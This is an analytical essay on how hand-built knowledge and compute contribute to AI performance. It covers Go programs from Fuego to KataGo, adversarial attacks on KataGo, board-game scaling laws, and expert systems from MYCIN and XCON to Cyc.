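In *Analyzing the impact of knowledge and search in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Haqiqat and Müller measured the value of Go knowledge in the program Fuego. The knowledge consisted of features of moves, such as whether a move captures a stone or how far it lies from the last one. People chose the features, and a learning procedure set their weights from game records. With equal numbers of simulations, a version without this knowledge won only 7% to 17% of its games against versions that had it. By the Elo formula, the features were worth about 275 to 450 points. That probably understates the value of all Fuego's knowledge, because both sides kept some simple rules and patterns for choosing moves in the simulated games.

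The version without features mostly did worse as both sides received more simulations. Haqiqat and Müller suggest that knowledge directs the extra search to promising moves, so knowledge and search reinforce each other. With 100 games per match, the results show more clearly that the features help than that their benefit grows with more simulations.

A player that used the features without any search beat the version without features when that version ran 100 simulations per move, lost to it at 300, and won only 2 games in 100 against it at 1,000. On their own, the features were worth a few hundred simulations per move, but they still added hundreds of Elo points to a player that ran 10,000.

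Researchers meanwhile moved from writing patterns by hand to learning them. The proceedings *Computer Games Workshop 2007* include a paper by Chen and Zhang on simulations guided by Go knowledge and one by Rémi Coulom on learning patterns from game records. Haqiqat and Müller report that Coulom's method predicted 34.9% of moves correctly, while deep neural networks later reached 55% to 58%.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

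AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, combined tree search with two neural networks. The policy network gave each legal move a probability, which directed the search towards likely moves. The value network estimated the chance of winning, and the program combined that estimate with the results of quick simulated games. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves and then improved it through self-play.

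Silver and colleagues compared the successive versions in a tournament with five seconds per move. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks.

| Version | Human input beyond the rules | Hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, beat the European champion in October 2015 | Expert games, hand-designed features and simulation rules | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 | Much the same | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
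| AlphaGo Master, beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 | Same kinds of input as AlphaGo Lee | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | Board symmetries | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. Its single network supplied move probabilities and an estimate of the winner, and this estimate replaced the simulated games used in earlier programs. At each turn in self-play, a search of 1,600 simulations produced better move choices than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict those choices and the eventual winner, so the network learned from the search and made the next search stronger.

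The biggest jump in the table, 1,119 Elo from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master, came while DeepMind was still using human games and hand-designed features. Master had a new network design and the new training method, both general. In a separate test with fixed training data, a more modern type of network added over 600 Elo, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. The version without human input gained a further 327 Elo, but its training run also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping that input.

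DeepMind also trained a network of the same design only to imitate human players. This network remained better than the self-taught one at predicting experts' moves. It was also the stronger player at first, but the self-taught network overtook it within 24 hours. This fits Sutton's claim that human knowledge helps early and holds a system back later. However, the imitating network learned from a fixed set of games, while the self-taught one kept generating new games. A fairer test would compare two self-play runs with the same design and compute, one starting from human games and the other from random play.

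Most of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from combining the network with search. Without search, its network was rated 3,055, which is 2,130 points below the full program but only 89 below AlphaGo Fan with its 176 GPUs. If the 40-day network ran at about half the speed of a smaller one that DeepMind timed, five seconds allowed roughly 10,000 simulations, and the gain from search averages about 160 Elo per doubling of simulations. Laskos found similar gains for Crazy Stone, another program with a neural network, in a small forum test, *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*. Doubling its thinking time added 168 Elo on a phone and 147 on a much faster PC, but each match had only 80 games, too few to show whether the gain was shrinking.

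AlphaZero removed still more Go-specific design. AlphaGo Zero had turned each position it played into eight training positions by rotating and reflecting the board, which changes nothing in Go. Chess lacks these symmetries, so Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped this step in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* and used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. They generated the self-play games on 5,000 TPUs. AlphaZero won 60 games and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, a lead of about 70 Elo with a margin of error nearly as large. It still received the rules and the grid layout of the board, and its type of network suits games in which local patterns mean the same thing anywhere on the board.

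### KataGo: the knowledge that still paid

AlphaZero proved that a program could do without Go-specific knowledge, given enough compute. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, measured how much extra compute this takes. His program KataGo used some Go-specific knowledge but also learned from self-play without human games. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years, compared with about 74 GPU-years for ELF. Wu estimated that KataGo's self-play games also used about 50 times less computation than ELF's.

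He then repeated about two days of training with one technique removed at a time. The last column shows how many times as much training each reduced version needed to reach the same rating.

| Technique removed | Wu's classification | Elo lost at equal compute | Extra training (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the amount of search between moves in self-play | General | 87 | 1.37 |
| Forcing some exploration, then removing its traces from the training data | General | 53 | 1.25 |
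| Network layers that combine information from the whole board | General | 176 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | General | 74 | 1.30 |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | Go-specific | 190 | 1.65 |
| Go features as inputs, with two small rules about ending the game | Go-specific | 161 | 1.55 |

The savings from the general techniques multiply to a factor of about 3.6 and those from the Go-specific ones to about 2.6, for a total of 9.1. Counted in doublings, the Go-specific share is a little over two-fifths, or a fifth if predicting the score and ownership counts as a general technique. Wu saw that technique as an example of a wider principle, that a network learns faster when it also predicts the parts that make up a result. Multiplying the savings assumes that the techniques work independently, and the total leaves a factor of more than 5 unexplained. Wu thought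 that several techniques would have shown larger benefits in longer runs and that some of the rest came from engineering differences.

The hand-designed ladder input shows how such knowledge saves compute. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a group on every move while the other keeps extending it, sometimes across the whole board. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. KataGo uses a short routine to mark which stones a ladder can capture, and the network receives those marks as input. Such inputs let the program reach a given strength with less training. The two-day runs can't show whether they also raise the strength at which improvement levels off.

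### Programs that beat KataGo and lose to amateurs

KataGo's later networks trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days and played far better than any human by the usual measures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents, called adversaries, specifically to exploit KataGo. The adversaries learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo and could consult its network to predict its replies.

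The first adversary beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. After KataGo was given a hand-written rule against early passing, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. The rule also weakened KataGo slightly, and it scored about 46% against its unmodified version.

The next adversary exploits a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

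| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's score | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo was already stronger than the best humans at the first of these settings. The last setting takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Each doubling of search over this range adds about 40 Elo. If that rate continued, KataGo would need roughly 16 times as much search as the last setting uses to win half its games.

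The adversary itself loses to human amateurs. One of Wang's colleagues, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones.

More training did not remove the weakness either, at least up to 2024. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for a small share of self-play games. That stopped the original adversary almost completely, but Wang and colleagues retrained it, and it then won 47% of games against the improved network at 4,096 simulations. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that a new adversary won 56% of games at 65,536 simulations against KataGo's May 2024 network, which had practised such positions for longer.

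Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo and the adversary in turn to beat each other, for nine rounds. The final KataGo resisted earlier attacks, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% of KataGo's compute won 81% of games at 512 simulations. Replacing KataGo's network with a transformer did not help. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only opponents like itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

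These results violate the Elo scale's assumption that one rating can predict a player's results against any opponent. A score of 97.3% would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, and therefore far above every human, but amateurs beat it. Its rating would depend almost entirely on whether it played KataGo or people. KataGo's rating still predicts its results against ordinary opponents, but it is a poor guide to the worst case, because the games used to calculate it rarely include an opponent that searches for one particular weakness.

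### Where the steps are

The best Go program's strength appears to rise in steps when plotted by year, but a single method improves without such steps as compute increases. MoGo's gain from each doubling of compute shrank gradually, and Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero learned smoothly throughout training. Even across different methods, a line fits the record reasonably well, and Thompson and colleagues estimate its slope at 246 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. Strength did jump in one of Wu's comparison runs when he switched to a larger network, but he suspected that the smaller network had trained on too little data.

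The large jumps in Go strength came from changes of method, first to Monte Carlo tree search and then to deep networks trained to guide it. Fuego's hand-designed features and KataGo's hand-designed inputs made existing methods stronger or reduced the computation they needed, but they didn't produce comparable jumps in these experiments.

Compute still helped determine when each change of method became worthwhile. Fuego's search without features scored 33% against the features alone at 100 simulations per move and 98% at 1,000. A programmer with a machine a tenth as fast could reasonably have chosen patterns over tree search. Similarly, the network trained on human games was stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first, so a laboratory with only enough compute for the first few hours of self-play would have had good reason to keep using human games.

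## Hex, Connect Four and Pentago: scaling measured under control

DeepMind changed the network, the training method and the hardware together between versions of AlphaGo, so researchers can't tell from its results how much compute alone contributed. Repeating AlphaGo Zero's training two hundred times at different sizes would be too expensive, but a researcher can do this for a small board game with a few graphics processors, using the same learning algorithm throughout and no hand-written strategy. Some small games also have programs that play perfectly, so researchers can measure how far each trained player falls short of perfect play.

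The board-game experiments below all use AlphaZero's method of self-play guided by tree search.

### Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two opposite sides wins. A game cannot end in a draw. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 cells. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and calculated their Elo ratings from about 700 million games, in which every player searched 64 nodes per move.

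He set the zero of the scale at the level of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. His best networks won about half of their 128 games against it. That is the best result anyone can expect against a perfect player, because each side moves first in half the games and a perfect player always wins when it moves first.

For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating that any snapshot had reached with a given amount of training compute. The curve is flat at the level of random play, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and flattens again at perfect play. On the rising part, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 500 Elo. Making the board one cell wider and longer multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 7, so a 9 by 9 board needs over 100,000 times as much as a 3 by 3 board.

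The larger boards provide most of the evidence for log-linear returns. In his fit, the rising line spans about 1,900 Elo and a 4,000-fold range of compute on the 9 by 9 board, but only 240 Elo and a threefold range on the smallest. He also used curves fitted only to small boards to predict the frontiers on larger ones, and the errors shrank quickly as he included more board sizes.

Jones summarised the slope by saying that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. Paul Christiano had pointed out to him that a simpler contest gives the same odds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with two numbers wins two times in three.

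Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove the general result. The best of *n* independent attempts beats the best of *m* with probability $n/(n+m)$, whatever the distribution of scores, provided that ties don't occur. In Elo, the difference is

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{n}{m},$$

or 400 points for every tenfold increase in attempts. This is the slope to expect from a player that tries more strategies at random and keeps the best one.

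The Hex networks gained 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, or about 150 per doubling. That gives a network with twice its opponent's compute an expected score of 70%, compared with 67% in the random-number contest. To check that the result didn't depend on the mix of opponents, Jones also rated every snapshot only by its games against one top player, and the slope rose to 600 Elo per tenfold increase. He had suggested that Hex might reduce to each player picking the best from a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, but he thought the match with the random-number contest might be a coincidence. The steeper slopes make the pool explanation less likely.

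He also looked for sudden jumps in performance and found none. A jump at some level of compute might have meant that a network had discovered a key idea, and a jump at some board size might have meant that the idea exists only in games above a certain complexity. He thought Hex's simple rules might explain the lack of jumps. Taking the best of many networks at each level of compute could also have hidden jumps that came at different points in different networks. But individual training runs also followed rough S-curves, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

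### Trading training for search

Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes per move on the 9 by 9 board. He found that training with ten times as much compute could reduce the inference compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen.

Whether longer training is worthwhile depends on how much the finished program will play. Suppose training takes 1 unit of compute and all the program's later games take *I* units. Training ten times as long takes 9 more units and saves 14/15 of *I*, so it reduces total compute once *I* exceeds about 10. If the program will play only a few games, searching more during play takes less compute than training longer.

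More training can replace search only until the search has shrunk to a single node. For a given network, going from 512 nodes to 1 is little more than two fifteenfold reductions. Each network's rating also flattened as its search grew. If training replaced search at the same rate in Go, which nobody has shown, AlphaGo Zero's network would need roughly 2,500 times as much training to play as well without search as it did with about 10,000 simulations.

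Jones had expected the same improvement in play to take much less compute at inference than in training. He argues that the two trade so evenly because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros separated network size from training compute, two inputs that the Hex frontier combines. They chose Connect Four, which offers at most 7 moves per turn, and Pentago, which offers up to 288. In Pentago, players try to line up five marbles on a 6 by 6 board, and they rotate a quarter of the board after placing each marble. Neumann and Gros trained every setting six times and rated more than 2,000 AI players in all.

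The table converts the measured exponents to Elo. The figures for network size apply when training is long enough not to limit the result, and those for compute apply when the network is the best size for the compute budget.

| Game | Input | Exponent of strength | Elo per tenfold increase | Expected score with twice the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Network size | 0.88 | 352 | 65% |
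| Pentago | Network size | 0.87 | 348 | 65% |
| Connect Four | Training compute | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | Training compute | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Hex | Training compute | about 1.3 | 510 | 71% |

Neumann and Gros suggested that whole classes of games might share the same exponents, because Connect Four and Pentago have nearly identical ones despite being very different games. Two games are weak evidence for that, and the compute exponent for Hex is more than double that of either game. Neumann and Gros don't know why, but they point out that Jones varied both the depth and width of his networks, while they varied only the width. They also left most training settings at their defaults, and tuning them could change the exponents. The exponents may therefore depend as much on the training method as on the game.

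When training was too short, Elo still rose linearly with the logarithm of network size, but the slope was lower. The slope increased with further training and then levelled off. When compute was limited, the best use of ten times as much was to make the network about 4.2 times as large, which left enough to generate roughly 2.4 times as many training positions. The best player for a given compute budget was still improving when the budget ran out, so it was better to stop training a large network early than to train a small one until it stopped improving.

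Smaller networks have an advantage when inference compute is scarce. Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four networks the same compute per move, so the larger ones could run fewer simulations. Larger networks played better up to a certain size, beyond which the trend broke down. That size was greater when the players had more compute per move. This may explain why a laboratory would choose a network that looks too small for its training budget. By the rule derived from Connect Four and Pentago, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to 100 times too small, though the rule may not apply to Go or chess, or to the type of network those systems used.

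Prediction error was a poor guide to playing strength. Neumann and Gros compared the networks' predictions of who would win with the answers from a perfect Connect Four program. As the networks grew, their error fell slightly and then rose slightly, while their playing strength improved steadily. But the test positions came from random games, and good players would rarely reach many of them.

### Common positions, and games where larger networks did worse

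Neumann and Gros later looked for the cause of these regular curves in the training games, counting how often each position occurred (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024). The counts roughly followed Zipf's law, a pattern also seen in word frequencies, in which the tenth most common item appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Random play produced a similar pattern, so the pattern comes largely from the way games branch.

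Under this law, positions ranked 101 to 200 occur about as often in total as those ranked 1,001 to 2,000. If a network learns the most common positions first, it covers about the same additional share of play each time it doubles the number it has learned. A smooth curve could then consist of many small steps, as one theory of language models also proposes.

Some evidence supports this account. The networks estimated common positions more accurately than rare ones, although the common ones come early in the game and took a conventional solver longer to solve. A position's frequency therefore seems to affect accuracy more than its difficulty does. Neumann and Gros also varied how randomly trained Connect Four players chose their moves, which changed how often positions recurred. The exponent for network size changed too, even in the range where the chance of choosing a best move stayed the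 same.

The theory doesn't yet explain the size of the exponents. The formula from the language-model theory predicts improvement only when position frequencies fall faster than in the simplest form of Zipf's law, but in the training games they fell at about that rate or a little more slowly. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that no full theory yet connects position frequencies to Elo.

In checkers and in Oware, a game of moving and capturing seeds, networks above a certain size played worse than smaller ones. The networks had not reached perfect play, since Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings. In both games, players capture pieces until few remain, so many games end in the same handful of positions, which become very common in the training data. The largest Oware networks predicted these endings better than smaller networks did, but openings worse. One of them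 learned the openings early in training and later partly forgot them.

Neumann and Gros suggest that the value of an opening position keeps changing as the players improve, while the result of a nearly finished game does not, so the network retains what it learned about endings but not about openings. This is still a hypothesis, and removing late positions from the training data didn't solve the problem. In 2022 they had suspected that the cause was the way Oware's board was encoded. In a toy game with a similar problem, large networks trained normally once each new version had to beat the old one before replacing it. A larger network can also represent any strategy that a smaller one can, so the decline looks like a training fault that better methods could fix.

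### One small chess network

In *Efficient Thinking*, Alsakka (2026) varied search, training data and network size one at a time in chess. His network had 3.45 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns, and he trained it on positions that Stockfish had evaluated. He rated the players against Stockfish at several limited strengths.

He self-published the paper as a white paper, posting it in full on TalkChess in July 2026, with the code and the trained network in a public repository. When a reader asked whether a language model had generated it, he replied that the experiments were his own but he had used Claude heavily for editing and writing. He said a journal version would follow. Nobody in the thread had repeated the experiments.

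| Input | Change | Elo | Total gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | No search to 800 simulations | 2448 to 2734 | 286 | 30 |
| Search | 800 to 12,800 simulations | 2734 to 2967 | 233 | 58 |
| Training data | About 50 million to 394 million positions | 2631 to 2734 | 103 | 35 |
| Network size | 3.45 million to 7.04 million parameters | 2734 to 2766 | 32 | 31 |

Alsakka concludes that search matters far more than data, and data far more than size. The last column, which divides his gains by the number of doublings, doesn't support such a strong ranking. He doubled search more than thirteen times, data three times and size once. Per doubling, data and size added about as much as search did over the first 800 simulations.

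The result for size is also too imprecise to show that larger networks don't help. Each rating has a margin of error of roughly 80 points, so the gain of 32 has a margin of about 110. The 106 Elo gained per doubling of network size in Connect Four is within that margin. A test with four times the parameters was unfinished when he posted the paper, and he notes that the larger networks may have needed longer training.

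Alsakka reports two of his own mistakes. One search method seemed to give the same strength in about a fifth of the time, but thousands of direct games showed it was about 200 Elo weaker at equal simulations. An apparent gain of 47 Elo from randomly altering networks and keeping the winners turned out to be a loss of 24 to 41 Elo. These corrections make the work more credible, but they also show how easily his rating method can produce false results. The best-supported finding is that more search keeps adding strength, since the total gain from 800 to 12,800 simulations clearly exceeds the error.

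### Systems without a perfect player to measure against

In small games, the rating curve gives little warning that the ceiling is near. Connect Four players improved along a straight line until they were almost perfect, so we can't tell from a straight line how much improvement remains without a perfect player for comparison. In Hex, Jones found that a straight line with a sharp bend fitted the data as well as an S-curve did, so we can't tell from his data whether progress slows gradually or stops abruptly.

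Fogelson and colleagues suggest that performance may be unbounded in games whose best strategy is unknown, depending on the game and on draws. Performance in chess and Go has a limit, because every finite game of this kind has a perfect strategy, even if nobody can calculate it. That limit may be too far away to affect today's measurements.

For tasks with continuous scores, Elo can keep rising even when the practical gains are almost gone. Suppose each attempt at a task scores somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The best of 10 attempts averages 0.909, the best of 100 averages 0.990 and the best of 1,000 averages 0.999. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds 400 Elo, because the rating depends only on which score is higher. Liu and colleagues compared language-model agents with this rate on open-ended programming and research problems. Several agents gained more than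 400 Elo per tenfold increase in tokens at first, but in the combined results all of them were gaining less than that at the largest budgets.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested forecasts in two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They treated each pair of trained players as opponents, gave both the same 1,024 game levels, and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Each tenfold increase in training compute added 241 Elo in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, close to the figure for Connect Four. The average game score was much harder to extrapolate than Elo.

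When Zheng and colleagues extended the lines to 100 times the compute used to fit them, the forecasts were about 80 Elo too high in both games. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in compute added only about 120 Elo for networks of the size their rule recommended, little more than half the predicted gain. The best Craftax players scored only 54% on the benchmark, so a ceiling on scores is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The settings may have suited the largest run poorly, or the returns may have begun to shrink. One run at that scale (repeated ten times with different random seeds) isn't enough to tell which.

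## Expert systems and Cyc: knowledge as the main input

An expert system solves problems in one specialist field by applying rules that its builders obtained from people who work in that field. It relies mainly on these rules and searches comparatively little, whereas chess and Go programs used hand-built knowledge to supplement search.

Dendral, which a Stanford team began in the 1960s, worked out the structure of a molecule from its chemical formula and laboratory measurements. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) lists how many structures Dendral still had to consider for the formula C₂₀H₄₃N as the team added knowledge. The last column converts each reduction into the equivalent increase in computing speed, since halving the number of candidates saves as much time as doubling the speed of a machine that tests them all.

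| Knowledge added | Candidate structures left | Worth in doublings of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | – |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 | 1.5 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 | 3.5 |
| Basic chemistry | 1,074,648 | 0.3 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 | 20.0 |

Together the additions were equivalent to about 25 doublings of computing power. Lenat and Feigenbaum made a similar comparison, with a machine of 43 million processors. But the NMR rules are used to interpret a second laboratory measurement, so the biggest step added data about the molecule as well as knowledge of chemistry. The figures also come from one molecule, with the knowledge added in one order.

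### One rule and one inference

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics for serious infections. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes its original 200 rules, which grew to almost 500 by 1978. Under one rule, if an organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and is aerobic (uses oxygen), there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.8, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.

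The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true) that the expert who supplied the rule chose. Facts about the patient have certainty factors too. Suppose MYCIN holds that the organism is gram-negative with certainty 1.0, rod-shaped with 0.8 and aerobic with 0.6. It takes the lowest of the three as its confidence in the whole condition and multiplies it by the strength of the rule:

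$$\min(1.0,\ 0.8,\ 0.6) \times 0.8 = 0.48.$$

If any of the three had stood at 0.2 or below, MYCIN would have ignored the rule.

MYCIN selects rules by working backwards from its goal. To recommend a treatment, it must first determine whether any organism needs treating. Under one rule, an organism needs treating if it is causing significant disease, and under another, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule can infer which part of the body the sample came from, so MYCIN prompts the physician for that information. This procedure is simple enough to suit almost any field, and MYCIN's competence comes from its rules.

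### MYCIN and the physicians

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested MYCIN on ten difficult meningitis cases chosen by a physician unfamiliar with the program's methods. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

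| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The result supports the claim that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists, but not that it was better. Even if all 80 ratings were independent, its score would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and the ratings covered only ten cases. Across all prescribers, five of the seven missed pathogens came from one case of tuberculous meningitis. The specialists also disagreed with one another. In one of the three cases where a majority of evaluators did not accept MYCIN's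 prescription, four had prescribed the same drug as MYCIN and the other four rejected it.

Yu and colleagues tested one version of the program, so their result is one point on a return curve. Testing the 200-rule version as well would have shown something about the curve's shape.

### XCON

The best-known commercial expert system checked computer orders. Customers of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) chose parts from a long list, and some orders lacked essential components or combined incompatible parts. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program called R1, later XCON, to correct the orders. It also drew diagrams showing how to arrange the 90 or so components of a typical system, according to McDermott's *The Formative Years*. DEC's factories used it regularly from January 1980.

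XCON reasoned forwards. When a partly finished configuration met a rule's conditions, the rule could add or change something, which might then satisfy the conditions of another rule.

In *R1 And Beyond*, DEC employee Polit reports that XCON had about 750 rules on delivery in 1980, about 1,000 a year or so later, and 2,500 by around 1984. Wright (1993) cites estimates of about 6,000 rules at its largest. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* says that by 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. Course material from the University of Auckland gives DEC's own claim as about $40 million. Neither savings figure comes with a calculation of what DEC would have spent without XCON.

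The larger program could do more than the early one, but nobody can calculate a return per rule from these numbers, because some of the new rules corrected mistakes, some covered new products, and others extended the program to more types of computer.

Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. The DEC engineers who took over XCON were mostly not AI specialists, and none of them knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon. DEC later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship for people who would maintain such systems. Polit does not say how many people were needed to maintain XCON.

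### Why further rules cost more

Rules looked easy to add. Shortliffe kept MYCIN's rules separate so that people could add a new one without specifying how it related to the others. The program would find the new rule whenever it was relevant.

However, separately written rules affect one another's conclusions. Suppose a second MYCIN rule supports the Enterobacteriaceae with a strength of 0.5. MYCIN combines this with the first rule's 0.48 to get 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74. That is reasonable if the rules rest on different evidence, but if both rest on the same laboratory result, MYCIN has counted it twice. Whoever adds a rule therefore has to consider the existing ones. When XCON grew from 750 rules to 2,500, the number of pairs rose about elevenfold, from about 281,000 to 3.1 million. Most pairs never interacted, but the maintainers had to find those that did.

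Experts could not just dictate what they knew, because they had never put much of it into words. Lenat and Feigenbaum describe the usual remedy, in which the program makes a mistake and an expert supplies the rule that would have prevented it. This works quickly at first. When 20% of a program's answers are wrong, an expert has to check five cases on average to find a mistake, but when 2% are wrong, the expert has to check 50. The remaining mistakes also tend to involve rarer situations, so each correction improves fewer future answers.

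The field an expert system covers also changes. Wright calls keeping the rules current XCON's most serious drawback, and cites a DEC estimate that 40% to 50% of its product knowledge changed every year. If that figure applied to the rules of 1984, DEC had to revise 1,000 to 1,250 rules a year, compared with average net growth of roughly 500 a year since 1981.

This turnover alone can make a system stop growing. If a team can write or revise *w* rules a year and a share *δ* of the *N* existing rules goes out of date, the number of rules changes by

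$$\frac{dN}{dt} = w - \delta N$$

and levels off at $w/\delta$. A team that can handle 1,000 rules a year, with 45% going out of date, ends up with about 2,200 rules and spends all its time on upkeep. The curve of rules against years saturates even if every rule is as useful and as easy to write as the first. A field in which facts seldom change would not have this limit, and everyday common sense is such a field.

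### The threshold prediction

Lenat, then at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped build Dendral, argued that returns to knowledge have thresholds. They sketched the returns within one field as an S-shaped curve, without measurements. A program needs some minimum of knowledge even to state the problem. Beyond that, each new piece helps more than the last until the program is as competent as a typical practitioner, and later pieces help less because they cover rare cases. They thought that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence in many useful tasks, and that doubling that number would take a program most of the way to full expertise. XCON loosely fits this pattern, since its first 750 rules could configure many orders but it needed several times as many to become dependable.

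Lenat and Feigenbaum's larger prediction concerned problems outside an expert system's field, where such systems failed abruptly. They wrote that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. People avoid such mistakes by falling back on general knowledge and on analogies with other subjects. They proposed to enter that general knowledge into a program by hand, starting with what the writer of an encyclopedia article assumes the reader already knows.

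They expected this to change how the program learned. People enter facts at a roughly constant rate. A program that reads text learns almost nothing at first, because it lacks the background to understand the sentences, but it learns faster as its knowledge grows. At some point reading would overtake hand entry, and the knowledge base would then grow by itself. Eventually the program would exhaust what people know and have to make discoveries of its own. A plot of unaided learning against hand-entered knowledge would stay nearly flat and then rise steeply, which is the stepwise shape. They placed every program written up to 1987 on the flat part.

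They also estimated how much knowledge the rise would require. They put the number of concepts people share at about a million, partly because 30,000 encyclopedia articles at 30 concepts each give 900,000. A program would need perhaps 20% to 50% of them. They expected a significant improvement from fewer than a million frames, each a record of facts about one concept. Building these would take about a decade, 200 person-years of work and $50 million. After about another decade of learning from text, the program would have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. They were far less sure of this timetable than of the claim that hard problems need specialist knowledge.

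Lenat and Feigenbaum rejected the idea that computing power could substitute for knowledge. They argued that when the number of possibilities multiplies with each step of a problem, a faster machine reduces the time needed only by a constant factor, while knowledge can reduce the number of possibilities at every step. They made an exception for fixed targets such as beating all humans at chess, where enough speed might suffice. They also thought researchers were wishing in vain for a neural network that would work if it were simply big enough.

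### Forty years of Cyc

Lenat had begun building the knowledge base, called Cyc, in 1984. The project was unlikely to succeed from the start. A profile, *Doug Lenat*, opens with his view that anyone with a 2% to 10% chance of dramatically affecting how the world works should take it.

Figures for Cyc's size come from scattered sources. Lenat's *CYC* (1995) reported about a million hand-entered axioms and a person-century of work. A critic quoted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut* said Cyc had 5 million assertions after more than 25 years. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) gives 15 million rules. The most detailed retrospective is an essay by Yuxi Liu, based on archival research and excerpted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025).

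| | Knowledge entered | Labour | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, 1987 | Under 1 million frames | About 200 person-years | $50 million |
| Reported, 1995 | About 1 million axioms | About 100 person-years | – |
| Liu's total, 2025 | About 30 million assertions | 2,000 person-years | $200 million |

Cyc's staff entered about 10,000 axioms per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 after that, which suggests that assertions did not become more laborious to write. Lenat and Feigenbaum had foreseen that the work per assertion could increase or decrease, because in a larger knowledge base it takes longer to find related concepts, but there are more existing entries to copy and edit. However, the counts may not be comparable, and later totals may include material that Cyc's staff imported or generated automatically.

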